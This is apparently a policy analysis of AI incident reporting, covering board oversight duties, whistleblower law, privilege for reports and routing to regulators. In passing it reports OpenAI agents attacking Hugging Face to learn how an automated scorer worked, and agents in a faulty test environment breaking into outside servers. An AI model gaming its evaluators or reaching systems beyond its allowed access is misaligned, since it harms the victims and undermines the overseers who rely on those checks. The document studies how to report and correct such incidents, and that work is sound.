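Scott Kupor, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, thinks existing corporate-responsibility law can help hold AI developers accountable, according to MeriTalk. For OpenAI and many other large American companies, the relevant law is Delaware's.

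The leading case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court restated the rule in 2006. Under its version, carelessness alone does not breach this duty. Directors breach it only if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it.

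Shareholders usually enforce the duty by suing the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the victims of an incident get nothing. Before the case can proceed, the shareholders normally have to persuade a judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Judges have dismissed most such cases, but shareholders succeeded at this stage in two that involved deaths.

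*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. Three people died in 2015 after listeria contaminated its products, and the company had to recall everything it sold. A shareholder obtained board records and used them to argue that:

- no board committee was responsible for food safety;
- the board had no regular time to discuss it;
- no rule required managers to tell the board about food safety problems;
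- managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes did not show that they had passed them on.

Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It let the case continue, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

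The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders, again relying on internal records, alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. They also said the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. In the settlement that followed, Boeing's insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman programme for employees.

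Neither case went to trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty. Still, the two rulings make it fairly clear that a frontier developer's board needs someone responsible for agent safety, a regular time to discuss it, and a rule about what managers must report. After the summer of 2026, directors would struggle to argue that control of the company's agents is a minor matter.

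However, they could defend themselves with quite a weak system. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over the SolarWinds hack, although he accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company and its board had allegedly not discussed it for 26 months. The directors had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. A suit over the Hugging Face attack could face the same obstacle, unless California proves in its case against OpenAI that the company acted illegally.

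Boeing's later history is another reason for caution, since it suggests that directors can hold regular meetings on safety and still not know what is happening on the factory floor. Its board set up a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The following month, an expert review for the aviation regulator found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

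Delaware law also imposes duties on the executives who decide what to tell the board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a judge ruled that officers must report serious warning signs in their area to the people above them. An executive who deliberately hides an incident from the directors could therefore be personally liable to the company.

OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit with no shareholders, so if it ignored its duties, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would probably be the ones to sue. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware rulings do not bind the courts that would normally judge its directors.

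### What audit committees can do

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened the audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Accord's committees have a similar role but much vaguer powers.

| | Audit committee under Sarbanes–Oxley | Board committee under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The committee hires, pays and oversees it | Each company "partners" with an auditor; the committee receives its reports |
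| Complaints from staff | The committee must have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones | Not mentioned |
| Advisers | The committee can hire its own, and the company must pay | Not mentioned |
| Standards | Outside bodies set common rules | The companies will develop them |
| Penalties | A stock exchange can remove a company without a proper committee; executives who certify false accounts can go to prison | None |

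Because the committee controls the auditor, the auditor is under less pressure to be lenient with managers. The complaints procedure lets an engineer raise a problem without going through an executive who does not want to hear bad news. A developer could adopt both voluntarily by changing its committee's charter.

Another useful rule dates from 1995. If an auditor of a listed company finds a probable illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and managers do not deal with it properly, the auditor reports to the full board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the regulator.

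A similar rule for AI would let the company act first and bring in the government if it did not. Managers could then talk to the auditor without fearing that every minor fault would reach a regulator. But auditors have seldom used the 1995 rule. An AI version would also need a clear trigger, such as the company's failure to tell a victim that an agent had accessed the victim's system. The rule would be too slow for an attack in progress, which needs to be reported directly to someone who can stop it.

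### Whether outsiders can fill the gaps

A board can halt a project the same day it hears of an incident. Directors can also read legally privileged advice, which even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see. That advice may contain the most candid account of what went wrong.

The board's main weakness is that it gets most of its facts from managers, who may have caused the problem. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so they may decide that the company is better off if a victim learns about a break-in later, or never. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission reduces this conflict on paper, but they still have to decide what the mission requires.

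A board also sees only its own company's incidents. Anthropic's directors could have ordered staff to stop using Irregular's faulty test environment, but they had no authority to make Irregular tell its other clients about the fault.

Kupor proposes that auditors report to boards and officials act as enforcers, which could fix some of these weaknesses. Auditors could help with the first, since they can check what managers told the directors against the logs. Officials could help with the other two by warning victims and comparing incidents across companies. But the Accord does not require anyone to send the auditors' findings to the government, and the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory power to demand them.

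Meta has worked under a more complete arrangement since it settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The settlement included a $5 billion penalty and required the company to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An outside assessor, whom the Commission can approve or remove, reports to that committee and the Commission. When a data incident affects at least 500 users, Meta must document it for the assessor and the Commission within 30 days of discovering it.

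This gave the regulator evidence it could use. In 2023 the Commission accused Meta of breaking the order, partly because the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The company disputed the accusation. A similar order for AI incidents would need a much shorter deadline than 30 days and would have to cover every frontier developer. The Commission obtained the Meta order only after accusing a single company of breaking the law, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute to cover every developer.

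## Protecting the people who report and the reports themselves

An engineer who reports an incident may lose her job, and a company that reports one may face fines and lawsuits. Whistleblower law is meant to protect the engineer from her employer, while confidentiality, privilege and safe harbours are meant to protect the company from whoever receives the report. These protections can conflict, because a rule that keeps a company's report secret may also stop an employee from talking about it.

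### What employees risk

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI in 2024. He could promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

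Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

### California's protections

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who takes certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this definition as covering a small safety team or everyone who works on information security.

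To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May would have struggled to show that the agents might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that, read literally, the law does not protect a warning about a risk of 49 deaths.

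Reporting a violation is often easier than reporting a catastrophic risk. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own published safety framework, and an engineer can report that without predicting how many people might die. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a violation to the government.

Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. The reporter gets a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the reporter accuses. This gives directors some facts that managers might not have volunteered, but sharing reports once a quarter is too slow for urgent warnings.

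An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This demanding standard helps employees when the company's motive is in dispute. The state's fine for retaliation deters much less. It is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, and a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much every 11 minutes.

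SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. It also does not list independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, among those who can receive protected reports. An engineer who tells an evaluator about a strange log may therefore have no protection under SB 53, even if her employer invited the evaluator in. That gap could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals.

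### When the accused runs the channel

SB 53 does not specify who should run the internal reporting channel. LawAI warns that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom employees may need to complain about. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously.

Suppose an engineer reports that the head of security, who also runs the reporting channel, closed an incident early to protect a launch date. The head of security can read the complaint the same day and check who opened the relevant logs, which may narrow the source to four or five people. He can also choose the investigator and write the monthly updates. If he is an officer, the company does not have to send him the quarterly report on the complaint, but SB 53 does not expressly stop him from drafting it.

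In 2016, Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, had the bank's security team try to identify an author of anonymous letters that criticised a senior recruit and Staley's role in hiring him. The attempt failed. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive AI incident reports from January 2027, fined the bank $15 million.

A developer can reduce this risk by routing complaints to an outside firm or the chair of the board's safety committee, so that no manager sees them first. The system should record everyone who opens a complaint, and the company should ban attempts to identify the reporter. Employees also need somewhere outside the company to report, in case they want to complain about the chair.

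### The EU's whistleblower tool

California's Attorney General takes reports directly from employees, but LawAI notes that the law does not guarantee them anonymity or confidentiality. The EU's AI Office offers more privacy through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report suspected breaches of the AI Act and attach documents. They can stay anonymous and still answer investigators' follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

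*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the whistleblower tool's intended users. The public can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but only by giving a name and contact details.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). An engineer in San Francisco might struggle to enforce European employment rights against a Californian company, so she would rely mainly on anonymity.

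### The proposed federal law

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed by three Republican and three Democratic senators, would protect AI workers nationwide. The lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Since the bill has sponsors in both parties, somebody may well reintroduce it.

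The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who go to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties for a danger to qualify. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back, with double back pay and interest.

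Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to close several gaps:

- A company could defeat a claim by pointing to some token response and calling it appropriate.
- An engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would get no federal protection, because the bill covers only violations of federal law.
- The bill does not expressly cover lost equity. An engineer who earns $300,000 and spends a year out of work would get $600,000 in double back pay, but she might have lost several million dollars in shares.
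- Staff at an independent evaluator would have no protection against the developer they were testing, because they don't work for it.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the law to include subsidiaries.

### Four ways to protect a company's report

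A duty of confidentiality bars the recipient from sharing a report unless the law allows it. California's exceptions are broad. Its emergency office and Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

An exemption from public-records law lets the recipient of a report refuse to release it to a journalist or competitor. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports. But the exemption does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy. If California sent a report to a federal agency, that agency would have to rely on exemptions in federal law to withhold it.

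An evidentiary privilege keeps a document out of court, and usually out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. SB 53 creates no privilege for incident reports, so developers have to rely on the ordinary protections for legal advice and for documents prepared for a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers' lawyers an outside firm's report on a large data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the bank had shared it with four regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees. The judge took this sharing as evidence that the report had ordinary business uses.

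After a ruling like that, a developer may hesitate to send a regulator its best analysis. Congress solved part of this problem for banks in 2006 by letting them show privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else.

A safe harbour, such as the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots or the one GovAI wants to test for AI developers, protects whoever files a report only from the authorities and claims that the law covers. For example, a Californian safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI from penalties in Australia, and it would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing unless it also covered private claims.

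### How hospitals protect their reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 combines confidentiality, a public-records exemption and privilege. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Hospitals were reluctant to share their analyses of errors, partly because state laws that protected internal reviews often stopped applying once a hospital shared a review with outsiders.

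Under the Act, a hospital collects reports of errors in a separate "patient safety evaluation system" and sends them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. This organisation compares reports from many hospitals and sends back advice. Health insurers and regulators cannot act as patient safety organisations.

The table sets out what the Act protects in hospitals, with rough equivalents for AI.

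| Evidence | Protected in healthcare? | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, bills and other original records | No | Agents' logs, messages and transcripts |
| Staff testimony about what they saw | No | Engineers' testimony about what the agent did |
| Analysis of causes, prepared for and sent to the patient safety organisation | Yes | Analysis of causes, prepared for a learning body |
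| Reports that another law requires | No, according to the health department | Incident reports under SB 53 |
| Evidence of a crime in protected material | Yes, unless a judge finds in private that it is material and not reasonably available elsewhere | An analysis revealing that an executive criminally hid an incident |

The Act also bars a hospital from punishing an employee who reports in good faith, whether through the hospital or directly to the patient safety organisation.

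Most of the disputes have concerned documents that serve two purposes. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court ruled that the pharmacy chain Walgreens could withhold reports of medication errors from the state regulator that licensed its pharmacists, because it had created them for its patient safety organisation. Kentucky's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2014, holding that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold information that state rules required it to record. Two years later the court added that a hospital that had met its state reporting duties could keep the rest of its safety system private.

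In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court also sided with patients. The state's constitution gives them a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and the court held that hospitals could not withhold required reports by placing them in the protected system. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a document could remain privileged even if the hospital created it for more than one reason. After almost 20 years, hospitals still could not be sure which documents the Act covered.

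The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those considered it worthwhile. Privilege may have made hospitals more willing to share, but the national database meant to combine their reports published its first data only in 2019, 14 years after the Act, so the lessons were slow to spread nationally.

### The case against protection

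Privilege takes evidence away from victims, and it could hurt victims of AI incidents more than it hurts patients. A patient has a medical record and knows roughly who treated her. Hugging Face had its own server logs, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. If a law also protected OpenAI's transcripts, Hugging Face would struggle to prove negligence.

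Regulators can lose evidence too, as the one in Illinois did. A company that expects an investigation could put damaging documents into the protected system and then claim it created them for safety. It could also report early mainly to gain immunity. Prosecutors sometimes give immunity to the first cartel member to confess, in return for evidence against the others. A developer that reports its own agent usually gives evidence only against itself, so the public would give up more than it gained by granting full immunity.

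Secrecy rules can also restrict the employees whom whistleblower law is supposed to protect. Under the Patient Safety Act, a person who knowingly discloses protected material that identifies a hospital can be fined, with exceptions such as reporting a crime to the police. An AI law should expressly let employees take protected analysis to a regulator.

### Drafting a narrower protection

Lawmakers can protect the analysis of an incident and still require developers to disclose the facts. An AI law could list the facts that never become privileged: logs, transcripts, dates, the systems an agent reached, and any credentials it took. A developer would have to give victims the facts that concern them, but it could keep its engineers' explanation of the causes out of court.

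CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyber incident reporting, has useful wording for documents with two purposes. It protects the report and records that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, so a company cannot make an existing email privileged by attaching it to a report. This rule is stricter than the one the federal appeals court applied to hospitals, and it should lead to fewer disputes.

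The protection should also exclude companies that hide incidents. In the earlier California example, a report costs a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and hiding the incident adds a $1 million fine if the developer is caught. Suppose a new protection cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million. If a company caught hiding an incident still pays the full $11 million, reporting is cheaper than hiding when the chance of being caught is above 18%. If the company gets the same protection after being caught, it pays only $3 million, and the threshold rises to 67%.

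Late reports should lose protection for similar reasons. Under a limit of 15 days from detection, for example, OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would not have qualified. The developer should have to prove when it detected the incident, because it holds the records.

Recklessness is harder to define. A developer that kept running a test after its own staff had recommended stopping it would be a fairly clear case. In June OpenAI's staff advised that stopping the hacking test "was not required", so a court would have to decide whether continuing was reckless or just a mistake. The law could make this decision easier by listing conduct that counts as reckless, such as switching off monitoring or ignoring a written recommendation to stop.

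A company that qualifies for a safe harbour should still compensate victims and carry out repairs. The safe harbour could reduce fines, which mainly punish the company, without making a victim such as Hugging Face pay for the damage to its own systems. Lawmakers could also give the protection an expiry date and compare the reports they received before and after it began.

### Securing the store of reports

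A body that received reports from every frontier developer would hold a list of ways to attack them, including some that relied on unfixed flaws. An early report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, might have described the flaws in JFrog's software before JFrog could repair them.

Attackers have broken into similar collections. In 2015 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read its private bug reports using a password that a staff member or volunteer had reused on another site. The reports described 53 severe flaws, ten of which were still unfixed when the intruder learned of them. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data.

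AI agents could also be a threat to the database of reports. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an automated scorer worked, and a database of failures in scorers and monitors would contain that kind of information. The database should therefore be unreachable from any developer's test environment. If officials use an AI model to analyse the reports, they should run it without internet access.

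SB 53 requires California's emergency office to let only staff who need them see reports related to internal use of models, but it sets no such rule for other incident reports. A shared body could divide each report in two. Most of its staff would see the dates, the systems affected and whether the agent was still active, while only a small technical team would see the instructions for reproducing the failure. The body would log every access and store whistleblowers' names separately.

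These limits must not stop warnings from reaching the people who can fix a flaw. The technical team could tell the affected supplier first, then send other developers enough detail to protect themselves, and publish more once a fix is available.

Reports also need protection while they are being sent. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described a flaw that had not yet been fixed, yet it went to an inbox for tips from the public. An encrypted reporting portal and a phone line staffed around the clock would have been safer and faster.

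## Routing one report to several recipients

After an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, its developer may need to tell its own board, the victim, a regulator, an inspector and a body that draws lessons from incidents. Reporting to several of them lets each make up for what the others lack, but each extra recipient takes up staff time in an emergency and may keep another copy of a sensitive report.

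### Two ways to combine recipients

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a combined system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, before any US state had a frontier AI reporting law. It would collect:

- mandatory reports, which regulations require from organisations, usually to a government agency;
- voluntary reports from individuals and groups, usually to an agency or a professional body;
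- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

CSET calls the system "federated" because one government authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and private organisations would adapt. A hospital regulator could add questions about patients, for example, but would still record the same basic facts as a transport regulator. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. The proposal draws on healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

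Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force suggested a different combination, in which auditors report to boards while officials verify and enforce. MeriTalk reports that he also expects developers to notify the government when problems arise and sees product-liability law as another way to hold developers accountable. He was speaking in a television interview, so many details are missing.

| | CSET's hybrid | Kupor's suggestion |
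|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations, volunteers and the public | Auditors; developers also notify the government of problems |
| Main recipient | A body outside the company | The company's board |
| Common format | Yes, with additions for each field | Not mentioned |
| Who investigates causes | An independent agency | Not mentioned |
| Comparison across companies | Part of the design | Possible if officials collect the auditors' findings |

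A government could adopt both CSET's design and Kupor's. CSET's is better for finding faults that several companies share, while Kupor's is better for getting one company to fix a fault quickly, because its directors can order the work that day.

Kupor's version depends heavily on the auditors. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, which would make it harder for managers to replace a strict one. Officials would also need the resources to verify the auditors' findings. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

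### One fault at three developers

In an invented example, a contractor called Larkfield rents the same closed test environment to three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. A faulty network setting lets agents reach the internet. Alder's agent guesses a password and enters a university's server, Birch's copies files from a small retailer, and Cedar's posts messages on a public forum. Each company sees a different symptom and assumes its own staff made a mistake. Each board hears of one incident at most, so none can see that the incidents are connected.

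A learning body could see the pattern if at least two developers reported to it. Suppose each reports with probability *p*, independently of the others. There are three ways for exactly two to report, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three report with probability *p*³. The chance of at least two reports is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

| Chance that each developer reports | At least two reports | At least one report |
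|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

To report an incident, a developer has to notice it and then decide to tell someone. If each developer has a 50% chance of noticing an incident and a 40% chance of reporting what it notices, then *p*, the chance that it reports the incident, is 20%.

The last column shows how much a learning body gains by following up a single report. If Alder's report names Larkfield, the body can ask Larkfield who its other clients are and ask them to search their logs. At *p* = 20%, that raises the chance of finding the pattern from 10% to as much as 49%.

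The formula also assumes that all reports go to the same recipient. Adding recipients that do not share reports can make a shared fault harder to find. If each developer that reports picks one of two such recipients at random, the chance that at least one recipient gets two or more reports is 70% at *p* = 80%, compared with 90% for a single recipient. With three recipients, it is 53%.

The formula's assumption that the three developers report independently is also doubtful. Their contracts with Larkfield may all contain the same confidentiality clause, or they may all rely on Larkfield's own software to detect stray connections. Each developer would then be more likely to report when the others do. In the extreme case, where either all three report or none does, the chance of seeing the pattern is *p*. That is higher than the formula's result when reporting is rare (20% instead of 10%) but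 lower when it is common (80% instead of 90%).

Developers may also wait for one another to report. If Birch and Cedar don't report because they expect Alder to, the learning body will never receive a second report.

### Following one report

Suppose Alder discovers that its agent has entered the university's server. The table shows a proposed route for Alder's report. Most of the deadlines are shorter than those in current laws.

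| Time since detection | Step | Who may see what |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Alder stops the agent, revokes its credentials and copies the logs. A manager calls the chair of the board's safety committee | The incident team sees everything. The chair learns what happened, who is affected and whether the agent has stopped |
| By hour 4 | Alder phones the university's security staff | The university learns which of its systems the agent reached, when, and which credentials it may have taken |
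| By hour 24 | Alder files a first notice with the regulator and the learning body | Both see the facts given to the university, plus the name of the test and its supplier |
| By hour 48 | Alder gives the inspector access to the evidence | The inspector sees full logs and transcripts, and can run the model and the test securely. Legal advice stays with Alder |
| By hour 72 | The learning body warns Larkfield's other clients, then other developers | They learn the version of the test, the faulty setting and how to check for it, but not the names of Alder or the university |
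| Days 30 and 90 | An auditor checks the corrective actions | The board and the regulator see every result. The public sees a summary once the fault is fixed |

The call to the chair can be very short. It matters most if managers disagree about whether to stop other tests, because the chair can bring the directors together to decide.

Alder tells the university before the regulator because the university may have to replace stolen passwords that still work. Alder should phone a person and then confirm the details in writing, since a message to a general inbox can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. If nobody at the university answers, the national cyber emergency team may know whom to call.

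The first notice should include a case number that appears on every later copy, so that Alder can correct all of them at once if it finds that the agent took more passwords than Alder first thought.

The warning can go out before the 72-hour limit. If Alder suspects the network setting on the first day, the learning body should call Larkfield and its other clients immediately, because their agents may still be online. A warning such as "check whether this environment can reach the internet" reveals very little.

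Once Birch and Cedar check, they will probably find incidents of their own. They will then have to notify their boards, victims and regulators, and the inspector can examine the three cases together.

### Checking the repairs

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the aircraft. The FAA could have made them compulsory but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. Factory records for another DC-10 listed its door as modified, but workers had not finished the job. In March 1974 that door blew off near Paris, and everyone on board died.

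The report of the first failure had reached an investigator, a regulator and the manufacturer, and all three knew what was wrong with the door, but nobody made sure the second aircraft was safe. A reporting channel for AI needs somebody to check repairs directly, because a developer can also mistakenly mark a repair as finished.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends that companies report incidents together with specific corrective actions. In the invented case, the list might look like this:

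| Corrective action | Owner | Due | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside connections in the test environment | Larkfield's head of infrastructure | Day 3 | Runs an agent that tries to reach a harmless outside server |
| Add an alarm for outside connections | Alder's head of security | Day 14 | Opens a connection without warning and times the response |
| Keep a separate copy of contractors' logs | Alder's testing manager | Day 30 | Requests the logs of a randomly chosen run |

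The auditor should check the first repair before testing restarts, rather than waiting until day 30. The auditor then repeats the check on day 90, because a software update could reopen the connection. The person responsible for an action should not be the one who marks it complete. If an action is late or fails its check, the auditor tells both the board and the regulator, much as Kupor suggests.

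Publishing the status of repairs also puts pressure on companies. The NTSB's public database of recommendations labels responses as acceptable or unacceptable. A similar list for AI could leave out the details of unfixed flaws but show how many repairs were overdue.

The learning body still has to ask whether Birch and Cedar made the same repairs. Larkfield can fix its environment for all its clients, but it cannot add an alarm inside Birch's systems. A regulator can follow up if Birch doesn't answer.

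### Conflicting deadlines and multiple copies

Suppose Alder's incident meets the reporting triggers of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Alder detects a break-in on 1 March and confirms on 4 March that its model was responsible. New York's 72 hours end on 4 March if they run from detection. The Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach start when Alder knows that its model was involved, so they end on 9 March. California's 15 days end on 16 or 19 March, depending on which date counts as discovery.

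Alder's staff would have to prepare three filings while still investigating. The filings might also contradict one another. If Alder tells New York that the agent took no passwords and later tells the EU that it took some, New York will be working from wrong information until Alder corrects its first report. Alder's lawyers may then slow down the next filing because they worry that a plaintiff will use the difference to suggest dishonesty.

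Cybersecurity already has this problem on a larger scale. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. The department recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms.

A single portal could take one form and send each regulator the parts that its law requires. Alder would file by the earliest deadline and correct that one record as it learned more. The regulators would first have to agree on the form and accept each other's wording. If the portal covered only one country, Alder would still have to handle the EU's deadline separately. The portal would need a backup phone line, because an agent that damages a network might take the portal down.

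Each extra copy also raises the chance of a leak. If each recipient that stores the full report has an independent 2% chance of a break-in each year, then with five recipients the chance of at least one break-in is almost 10%. Recipients can reduce the risk by storing only the short notice themselves and reading the logs in one secure place.

### Recipients that wait for one another

A joined system can fail even when every recipient gets the report on time. In the invented case, the regulator might assume the learning body is calling Larkfield's other clients, while the learning body waits for the inspector to confirm the cause. The inspector might think warnings are the regulator's job, and meanwhile Birch's agents can still reach the internet.

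The experts at The Future Society's meeting described a related gap. Government AI safety institutes have much of the technical expertise that regulators often lack, but only the regulators can enforce rules, and few formal arrangements connect the two. An institute might therefore understand a dangerous fault but have no routine way to get a regulator to act on it.

The first notice could name one recipient as the lead, by default the regulator. Every recipient would reply within a few hours, saying who is handling the case, what that person will do next and by when. If a recipient did not reply, Alder would phone a second contact. The lead would keep a list of jobs, such as warning Larkfield's clients, and reassign any that nobody had accepted.

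Regular drills would show whether people know their jobs. The Future Society notes that aviation and nuclear power require such drills, while many organisations have never tested their plans for AI incidents. A useful drill would be to send a fictional report late on a Friday and measure how long it takes a person at each client to check a setting.

### Protected analysis and enforcement

If the law protects engineers' analysis but not the facts, a joined system has to keep the two in separate files. The regulator receives the logs, dates and list of affected systems directly from Alder. The learning body receives these too, along with the engineers' explanation, which might include an admission that they ignored an alarm because it often went off by mistake. It cannot pass the explanation on for use in a penalty case. If the explanation reveals that an agent is still attacking someone, the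 learning body must be able to give the regulator the facts needed to stop the attack.

A leak can damage the regulator's case as well as Alder's trust. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, limited immunity so that he would testify about the Iran–Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. Prosecutors could not then use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced witnesses, and prosecutors dropped the case the next year.

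A regulator for AI could avoid a similar dispute by recording when and where it obtained each piece of evidence. Its enforcement staff should not attend meetings where engineers discuss protected analysis. As a result, the people deciding on a penalty may know less about the causes than the learning body does, but they can still ask an independent inspector to establish the causes from the logs.

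### Reports that cross borders

If Alder was in California, Larkfield's servers were in Canada and the university was in Japan, no single national regulator could easily handle the whole incident. Most experts at The Future Society's meeting wanted countries to use common definitions and reporting standards, partly because companies might otherwise choose the countries with the weakest rules. Others doubted that countries with different institutions and views of risk would agree on them. The meeting's report recommends connecting national systems without making them identical.

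Countries could start with a common reporting form more easily than with a common law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including the harm and the system involved. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. If California and Japan both used it, their officials could at least compare the two accounts of Alder's incident. But the framework does not require Alder to report, or California to forward the report to Japan.

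The United States and China have agreed to create a direct channel between governments. Earlier talks, in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites attendees who said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The two governments returned to the idea of a channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

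In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use that phrase. The White House announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents qualified or what information the governments would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

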